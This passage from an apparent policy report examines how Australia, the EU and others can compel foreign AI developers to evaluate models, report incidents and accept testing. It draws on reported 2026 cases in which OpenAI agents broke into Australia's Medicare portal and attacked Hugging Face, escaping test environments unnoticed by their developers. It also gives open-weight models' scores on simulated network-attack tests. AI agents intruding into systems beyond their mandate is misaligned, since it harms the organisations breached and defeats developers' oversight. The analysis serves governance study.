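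A reporting duty would have removed only part of the delay. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived by about 15 August, almost four weeks sooner. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, so only better monitoring of its own agents would have shortened that period. The Australian government caused the last nine days of the delay.

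### What Australia could compel

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew in from the United States and began with an apology. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but now thought it better to give notice even with partial information.

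Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is the most important admission for other governments because a country can't punish a breach it doesn't know about. In terms of the compliance condition, the chance of losing the market was close to zero until OpenAI chose to report the breach.

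By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. It was also disclosing incidents faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitored training in real time. These notices helped Australians, but OpenAI gave them voluntarily and could stop.

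Australia had full control over its own systems. It could take the portal offline, examine the server's logs and move the data somewhere safer. For nearly everything else it needed OpenAI's cooperation:

- **Notice.** Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that AI companies alone decide whether to disclose such incidents. California's law would probably not have required a report to Californian officials either, because nobody was hurt.
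- **Evidence.** Australian analysts used their own logs to check OpenAI's account of what the agent did, but the record of the agent's run was with OpenAI. When officials arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, it was for five days later.
- **Publicity.** The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to announce the breach before the government was ready.
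- **Testimony.** The committee got a senior executive, though it didn't get Altman, and it had no practical way to bring him from California.

A prosecution was possible in theory. Several Australian experts called for one, but the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has tested the claim, carried by HeadTopics, that the agent broke no current law. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, he did not answer directly. Crimes of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in.

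Even after a conviction, Australia would still have faced the problem of enforcement. It could have fined whatever business OpenAI has in the country, where the company has a team, but the people who ran the agent were elsewhere. A ban on OpenAI's products would have cost the company revenue, but it wouldn't have kept the agent out, because OpenAI had never offered the agent to Australians and it came in through a public website.

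AI companies want more from Australia than access to its customers. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that data centre approvals came under closer scrutiny after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sought looser copyright rules for training. A government that can refuse a data centre or a change in the law has more leverage than its share of a developer's sales suggests, though many countries have nothing similar to offer.

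### Australia's planned law

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. It published the recommendations but not the full report. Under one recommendation, officials would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

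Ministers promised to go further than the recommendation. They plan a dedicated AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to take no reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm. The government expects to publish national standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027.

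Under the compliance condition, the reporting duty should be the easiest for Australia to enforce. A report costs little, and OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a duty. Companies that report on time can also expect some protection from penalties, so they risk less by being honest. Finding incidents costs more. OpenAI said its review of past runs cost over $500,000 a day, a rate that would pass $50 million in about 100 days. But one review serves every country, so Australian revenue alone doesn't have to cover it.

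Independent checks will be harder to require. They could delay a release or reveal trade secrets, and a developer that lets in Australia's testers may have to let in those of twenty other governments. If a developer decided that operating in Australia wasn't worth this, it could withhold its newest model from the country. Australians would then lose access to the model, but people elsewhere could still use it to attack them.

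### Rules for local deployers

A state has much more power over local businesses that use a model than over a developer abroad. Hacker and colleagues argue in their second piece that even small states can enforce rules on these deployers. For example, a Kenyan regulator can inspect a hospital in Nairobi that uses an American model to decide which patients to see first. If the hospital breaks the rules, the regulator can fine it or stop it from using the product without help from an American court.

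Large technology companies have often escaped enforcement because they know far more than their regulators and can hire away the regulators' best staff. Hacker and colleagues expect these problems to be milder among deployers, because building a product on an existing model is much like ordinary software development. Many small companies can do it, and a regulator can find people who understand it. Companies that obey the rules also have a reason to report or sue competitors that don't. Deployers would gain from stricter rules on developers, since they would get safer models and share liability with the developers.

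The argument depends on keeping this market competitive, as Hacker and colleagues accept. It also assumes that people use AI through a local business. When someone in Lima opens an account with OpenAI, there is no local deployer, and Peru again has to deal directly with a company in San Francisco. A state can do less through deployers as this direct business grows.

The mapping offers some support for their view. Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators issued 15 of the 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Japan's government makes suppliers of generative AI pass tests before it buys from them, and again after a major update to the model. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as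 AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although the industry resisted at first.

Such rules can also put some pressure on developers. A bank that must document its supplier's security will ask the developer for the records, and the developer has a reason to provide them if enough banks ask. The compliance condition applies here too, so a small country's banks may have to accept whatever the developer already publishes.

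Deployer rules work best for harms that come from how somebody uses a model. They can address a hiring tool that rejects women, a hospital system that gives bad advice, a bank that leaks its customers' data or a shop that presents a chatbot as a person. A regulator can require a human to check decisions, or ban a use altogether, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Rules for local deployers can't prevent someone abroad from using the same model to design a weapon or attack a local power grid, because that person is not a local deployer. They also can't deal with a model that a criminal downloads and runs privately, unless the police find the criminal. Even perfect deployer rules would not have applied to the Medicare breach, because no business in Australia had deployed the agent.

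### Testing by consent

A government can also ask developers to let it test their models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does for frontier models. Its staff measure what a model can do, try to get past its safeguards, and run human uplift tests, which compare what people can achieve with and without the model. Uplift tests matter for weapons because they show whether a model adds anything to what a determined person could find out anyway. Schwab and colleagues found such tests mentioned in only two of the documents they mapped, one British and one from the EU.

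The institute has no statutory mandate. It tests models that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a company to change a model or delay a release. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Developers have reasons to consent. Expert testers may find a dangerous flaw before an attacker does, and cooperating earns developers some credibility and the goodwill of a government that might later regulate them. Because C is small, even a country with a modest market can get access if its testers are good enough. Britain has paid for good testers. Hacker and colleagues put the institute's budget at €116 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office when they wrote.

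Testing by consent can protect people outside the country that pays for it, because a fix the developer makes in training reaches users everywhere. It is also the only way a deployer state can change a model's abilities before anyone uses it, and it does not rely on a threat the state may be unable to carry out.

Its weakness is that the company with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse. A developer can also submit one model and hold back another, or allow too little time for testing. According to Schwab and colleagues, outside evaluators have reported inconsistent access and having days rather than weeks to test. Even Britain's institute was reportedly still waiting for the newest Mythos in September.

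Testers also can't see what happens in training runs unless someone shows them. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but the institute learned of the breach three months later, after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told it.

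## How far access to the European market binds foreign developers

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model from any company that offers one in the EU, and can fine a company that refuses, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute has to ask. The EU hosts no frontier developer, but these powers and its roughly 450 million consumers make it the best test of whether a large market can replace authority over a company's headquarters. If the EU can't get a developer in San Francisco to meet safety duties, no other deployer state is likely to manage it alone.

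### The AI Act's duties for models

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. At the first level, a company must document how it built the model, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to interface, a think tank, open-source models are exempt from the transparency requirements unless they carry systemic risk.

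The second level of duties applies to models with systemic risk. This means risks from the most capable models that have a significant impact on the EU's market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. Schwab and colleagues explain that a company can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

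The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue threshold. A developer with little revenue could therefore face a large fine in Europe for a failure that carries none under the American state laws. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity to be covered. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore has the heavier duties in the EU but falls outside the Korean category.

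*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes three linked duties for models with systemic risk. A company must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. It must document the results so that regulators and customers can check them. It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Incident reports show what earlier evaluations missed, so each duty is more useful if the company carries out the others. The Act also requires the company to protect the model against theft.

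The American state laws mostly require a company to follow its own plan, while the AI Act directly requires it to evaluate a model and reduce the risks. But the Act's definition of risk is less helpful to people outside Europe than the American definitions, because it refers to the EU's market. It might not cover a model that made fraud in Tagalog much easier. The difference hardly matters for biological weapons, since a model that helps somebody make one also threatens Europeans.

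### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) stresses that a company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in another way.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the safety and security chapter, a company must analyse at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company evaluates the model, adds safeguards if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, and repeats the process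 until the risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model. As in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but in Europe a regulator can examine the model and disagree.

The Code also gives signatories two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's parameters counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law requires a report only after a death or injury. Christoph pointed out in February 2026 that the criteria for a serious incident were still partly unspecified, which leaves companies some room to decide that an event doesn't qualify.

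Most large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, as did France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Meta and the Chinese companies have the same legal duties as the others, but they have to persuade the AI Office that their own methods of compliance are good enough.

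Much of the Code was familiar to the companies that signed it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had voluntarily promised. Where the two overlap, the Code changes little at first, but it gives companies a reason to continue those practices and keep those promises. It doesn't preserve every promise, however. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, although it had already signed the Code.

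### What a violation could cost

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, require a company to comply or to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the maximum exceeds €15 million for companies with turnover above €500 million.

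Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU. The maximum fine is €600 million. If an evaluation that the Act requires costs €50 million, running it saves the developer money if skipping it carries more than a one in twelve chance of the maximum fine. Losing the EU market would cost the developer about €11 million a day in sales, which would exceed the fine after 55 days. Under the same compliance condition, the EU has far more leverage than the Philippines because the revenue at stake is about 200 times as large.

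The EU can also collect fines from the large American developers, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have subsidiaries in Ireland. A developer with no office in the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, which gives the Commission a contact but no assets to seize. A Chinese company that releases its model for public download may have no property and little revenue in Europe. Collecting a fine from it would be nearly as hard as in the Philippine example, and a recall could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

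Leverage also depends on how likely officials are to notice a violation. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Iradukunda for the ILINA Program, which warns that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, so companies may end up leading the Code's implementation. The small number of frontier developers helps, because 36 people can examine a few models properly, but they would struggle to keep up with every new version.

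### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has moved quickly to ask questions and, so far, has punished nobody.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal information requests |
| 9 October 2026 | The Commission convenes its scientific panel to discuss the agent incidents |
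| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic receive further questions about the incidents |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Reported date for formal proceedings against both companies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |

The AI Office titled its August request "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that it was more complicated than the title suggested. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models, through which it could learn of problems that a developer would not report itself.

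After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Commission began to talk openly about stronger measures. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the later requests to reporters in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the first round covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models on the market. The AI Office was still analysing the answers in November. The later requests covered how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had, which models were involved and which incidents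 took place in Europe.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The EU was in a better position than Australia, which had no right to a report. But a company can't report what it doesn't know, even when the law requires it to report, and much of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI had recorded the breach.

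Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Its record under other technology laws suggests that any penalty would take a long time. It opened a case against the social network X under the EU's law on online content in December 2023 and issued the first fine two years later. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a decision that took two years would concern models that few people still used.

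### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, entered into force in late July 2026. Its main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The rules for most of these uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* argues that the EU proposed the delay because the compliance infrastructure wasn't ready, and calls this a structural deficiency in the framework.

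The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place, along with the August 2026 start of the Commission's powers over them. For people abroad, these duties were more useful to keep than the rules on how AI is used, since a rule about how a bank in Lyon uses AI does little for customers in Lima. But the law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September that many of the issues most important to model providers were still unclear.

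Since 2 December 2026, the package has also banned anyone from offering or using AI systems in the EU that generate sexual imagery of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For the developer in the example above, 7% would be €1.4 billion. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, which the American frontier laws don't allow.

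On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. An app store with a large European business has more to lose than an anonymous developer, so putting pressure on stores is a practical way to reach developers the EU can't easily find. This pressure may do little outside Europe, because a store can remove an app for European users and keep it available in Manila.

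### Bradford's conditions

The hope that European rules will protect people outside Europe rests on the Brussels effect, the idea that the EU can set standards for the world without asking other countries to agree. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) traces the term to a 2012 paper by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Companies may adopt the European standard everywhere because that is cheaper than keeping several (the *de facto* effect), and foreign legislatures may copy the European law (the *de jure* effect).

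Bradford's theory has five conditions, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* applies to AI:

1. The EU's market must be large enough that companies don't want to leave it.
2. The EU must have the capacity to write and enforce the rules.
3. Its rules must be strict enough that a company that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
4. Stricter rules must not drive demand elsewhere. European consumers, for example, are unlikely to move abroad to escape a regulation.
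5. The product must be non-divisible, meaning that making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is impossible or not worth the cost.

The first condition holds for a company that sells access to its models, though less so for one that gives them away. The second is doubtful because there are so few evaluators. The Act comes close to meeting the third, since hardly any other jurisdiction has a binding duty to evaluate models. The fourth mostly holds, because the rules apply to sales in Europe and a developer can't avoid them by training its model in Texas. Most of the argument is about the fifth.

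### Can a company split its safeguards by market?

Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing answers. In an April 2026 article, Christoph argues that companies can limit their AI compliance to Europe, which was impractical under the EU's data protection law. That law made companies rebuild the systems that collect and store data, and it then made no economic sense to run a second system with weaker protections elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same trained model everywhere and prepare the full risk assessment and disclosures only for Europe. Preparing two sets of paperwork adds little to the cost of building the model.

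Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures act on the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so signatories would apply the measures worldwide.

These views differ over how much of the Code changes the model, but they are closer than they first appear. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the duty to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the model, and thinks the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it sets its requirements early enough.

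A company has reason to weaken a safeguard outside Europe if doing so saves more than maintaining two versions costs. The figures below, in millions of euros, are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

| Safeguard | Cost of a separate version | Saving outside Europe | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the AI Office | 0 | 2 | Europe only |
| Filter on the company's servers | 1 | 40 | Europe only |
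| Refusals trained into the model | 30 | 5 | Same everywhere |

A filter uses computing power on every request, so a company can save a lot of computing by switching it off for most of the world. A second trained model needs its own testing and updates, and would attract only the few customers who want a more permissive version. Iradukunda is therefore right about refusals, and Christoph is right about reports. The Code's safety chapter includes both kinds of safeguard, so it is unlikely to spread as a whole.

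Withholding a model's parameters is harder to limit to Europe than any of these safeguards. If a company decides that a model is too dangerous for people to download in Europe, it can't safely publish the parameters anywhere, because somebody will copy them into Europe within hours. Evaluations also have effects outside Europe that paperwork alone doesn't, because the company can't confine what it learns to one market. If it finds while preparing its European report that its model helps with nerve agents, and sells the model elsewhere without a fix, a victim's lawyer could later ask why.

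### What companies have done in Europe

The clearest cases of companies treating Europe differently concern privacy:

- **ChatGPT in Italy.** In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later with clearer notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.
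- **Bard.** Google launched its chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most other countries, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
- **Llama.** In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 then excluded people and companies based in the EU from using those models.

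These cases fit Christoph's view better than Iradukunda's. Italy got a quick response, but most of the changes were to notices and account settings, and some applied only to Europeans. Meta used a licence to separate the European market from the rest, which was almost impossible to do technically. Anyone could still copy the parameters into Europe, but a European business that used them would breach the licence. A company that wants to avoid European duties can therefore publish a dangerous open-weight model elsewhere and leave Europeans to deal with the copies.

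There seems to be no public case of a company withholding a frontier model from Europe because of the AI Act's safety duties. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for Mythos, but the delay was due to the American export order and a dispute over how the agency could use the model. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that companies may reasonably delay products in the EU because the legal consequences of a failure are hard to predict. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU.

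Evidence that European safety rules have changed a model for everyone is just as weak. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos matches EU guidance on systemic risk, which suggests measures such as vetting users, releasing a model in stages and keeping its parameters private. But Anthropic restricted Mythos four months before the Commission's powers began, and its stated reason, to give defenders a head start, would apply without any EU law. The filter it added to Fable 5 in June runs worldwide, even though filters are easy to switch off by country. Anthropic added it under pressure from Washington, but the case shows that a company may keep a divisible safeguard everywhere when a failure would be embarrassing enough, a possibility the table leaves out.

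### Few governments have copied the Act

The *de jure* effect looks weaker still. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that, apart from Peru, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's had not passed by the end of July 2026. Chatham House likewise concludes that the Brussels effect has not yet appeared in AI, and that many governments that might have followed the EU have moved away from strict rules or towards deals with the United States or China.

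South Korea borrowed the idea of a compute threshold but chose a different number and added its own conditions. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* argues that Bradford's theory explains the Act's influence abroad less well than "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different rules for a shared problem and learn from each other's results. Korea's law looks like an example of this. It helps Koreans, but a developer then has to meet two sets of requirements, and the EU decides only one of them.

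Lancieri argues that pressures on governments and companies favour clubs of countries with similar interests over a worldwide standard or European control of everyone else's rules. Governments use AI rules to promote their own interests, while companies try to influence the rules or benefit from differences between them. When countries' rules differ, companies can exploit the weakest (regulatory arbitrage), but they also have to cope with many incompatible requirements. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, advises the EU to build a common approach with the middle powers, which would be such a club.

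The political situation has also changed since the EU's data protection law spread. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that such rules once succeeded abroad partly because few people were paying attention, and that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. American tariff threats support his argument. But the incidents of 2026 may have helped the Commission, because a case about agents breaking into European companies is easier to defend than one about missing documents.

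### Models and conduct outside the Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the EU market. A developer that sells a model only in Asia owes the AI Office no evaluation or incident report, even if the model is as capable as any sold in the EU. The developer would still have no duty under these rules if a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, whether in Manila or in Paris. Even a recall removes a model only from the EU market.

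The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe still has to assess it before release, so European rules can influence some of its work in California. But the exemption makes it unclear whether the Act covers the recent incidents, in which agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests and internal use.

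A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. But if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU's market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face, the Act becomes applicable. According to the article, this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The companies would have a serious argument, since a company doesn't normally place a product on a market by losing control of it.

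Bloomberg's sources describe a different theory, that the incidents show risk assessment failed during internal research. That theory would be easier to defend if the agents ran on a model the company already sold in Europe, because the duty to assess that model's risks would clearly apply. The companies could also object that the Hugging Face attack happened in July, three weeks before the Commission's powers began.

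Even if the Commission wins on both points, its interpretation covers an escaped model only when the escape affects the EU, so an unreleased agent that broke into a Philippine ministry would not be covered. The American state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, though their incident rules are narrow. If a developer never offers a model in Europe and keeps it under control, the developer has no duties for that model that the EU could enforce, and Europeans depend on American law much as Filipinos do.

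## How frontier capability spreads beyond the regulated developers

A safety rule on OpenAI or Anthropic limits what people can do with those companies' models, but an attacker can switch once a developer outside the rule offers a model with the same dangerous ability. That developer could be a company that publishes an open-weight model nearly as good, a newcomer once training becomes cheap enough to afford, a company that trains in a country without rules, or a regulated company that has moved away. Someone could also copy or steal a model.

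### How far open-weight models trail

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor or ban users, update its filters, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI measured how far they lagged behind the world's best models in general capability from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, the open models were four months behind and scored 8 points lower on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

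The test for catching up was generous. The researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the leader's, the gap grew to six months. The real gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

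The institute's own tests covered only hacking. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a Claude model that was five months older.

A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

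The institute treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, unlike well-defended real ones. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results don't show how far open models trail in biology, or how soon they will match Mythos, which was a much larger jump than usual.

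Other estimates of the lag are similar. In June, Andrew Strait, an official at the institute, suggested five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different general index and found GLM-5.2 level with a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for hacking.

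| Comparison | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, 2023 to October 2025 | Best available each day | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| General capability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Separate hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months | UK AISI |
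| Long simulated attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The table suggests that the lag is usually well under a year. The methods differ too much to tell whether it is growing or shrinking.

In July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

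Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). That estimate is rough because it is based on one success in ten, but it shows why a low success rate gives limited protection when nobody can cut off the user. Moonshot later released the parameters, according to TechInformed.

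### The delay that a rule on closed models can buy

Suppose an American company builds a model with a new dangerous ability in January, and the law makes the company adopt safeguards that nobody can get past. An attacker then has to wait for an open-weight model with the same ability. If open-weight models lag by six months, the law delays the attacker until July, and stricter safeguards on the closed model would not lengthen the delay.

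Delaying the closed model's release may not help either. If the law delays it until May, and the open developer's work doesn't depend on it, the open model still arrives in July. Hospitals and software companies then have only two months to use the closed model for defence, instead of six. Holding the closed model back longer would delay the attacker only if the open developer had been learning from it.

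After an open model is released, its hardware requirements give governments a little more time. The largest models need several expensive chips, so most users must rent servers, and a cloud company could refuse to serve a suspicious customer. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. After that, a person can run a comparable model at home without going through any company.

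The US government has focused mostly on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing scheme has so far not covered open models. American officials could apply a rule to an American company's open release, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the strongest open models now come mainly from China. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Persuading one of them to stop publishing would therefore probably not be enough.

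Developers can also stop publishing for commercial reasons. In April 2026 Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open release, offered Muse Spark only through its own servers, and Alibaba has done the same with some of its Qwen models. The lag would lengthen if other leading developers followed.

However, ending open release would harm deployer states in some ways. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it when Washington suspends access to a closed one, as it did in June. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Open release frees these users, but also attackers, from dependence on the American government.

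### Cheaper training and fixed thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed falls to a tenth after log(10)/log(g) years. A capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^25 after 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or after 1.3 years if it improves sixfold each year.

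| Yearly improvement | From 10^26 to 10^25 operations | From 10^26 to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

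DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute, according to compute estimates that Epoch AI published with its study of open models. That implies that compute efficiency improved at least 2.8-fold a year. The figure is rough because it rests on one pair of models, and DeepSeek may have gained by learning from OpenAI's work.

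More efficient training makes it much cheaper to match an existing model, even if chip prices don't fall. If a model takes 10^26 operations and $80 million to train today, training an equally capable one would cost $8 million after a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that. The full cost would be higher, since a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, but a newcomer can skip some of the experiments that the first developer had to run.

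Fixed compute thresholds therefore cover a given capability only temporarily. If an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a new developer could reproduce it below California's threshold after about 18 months if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or 11 months if it improves sixfold. The new developer would have no duties under the California, New York or Illinois laws, even though its model would be as dangerous as the one those laws covered.

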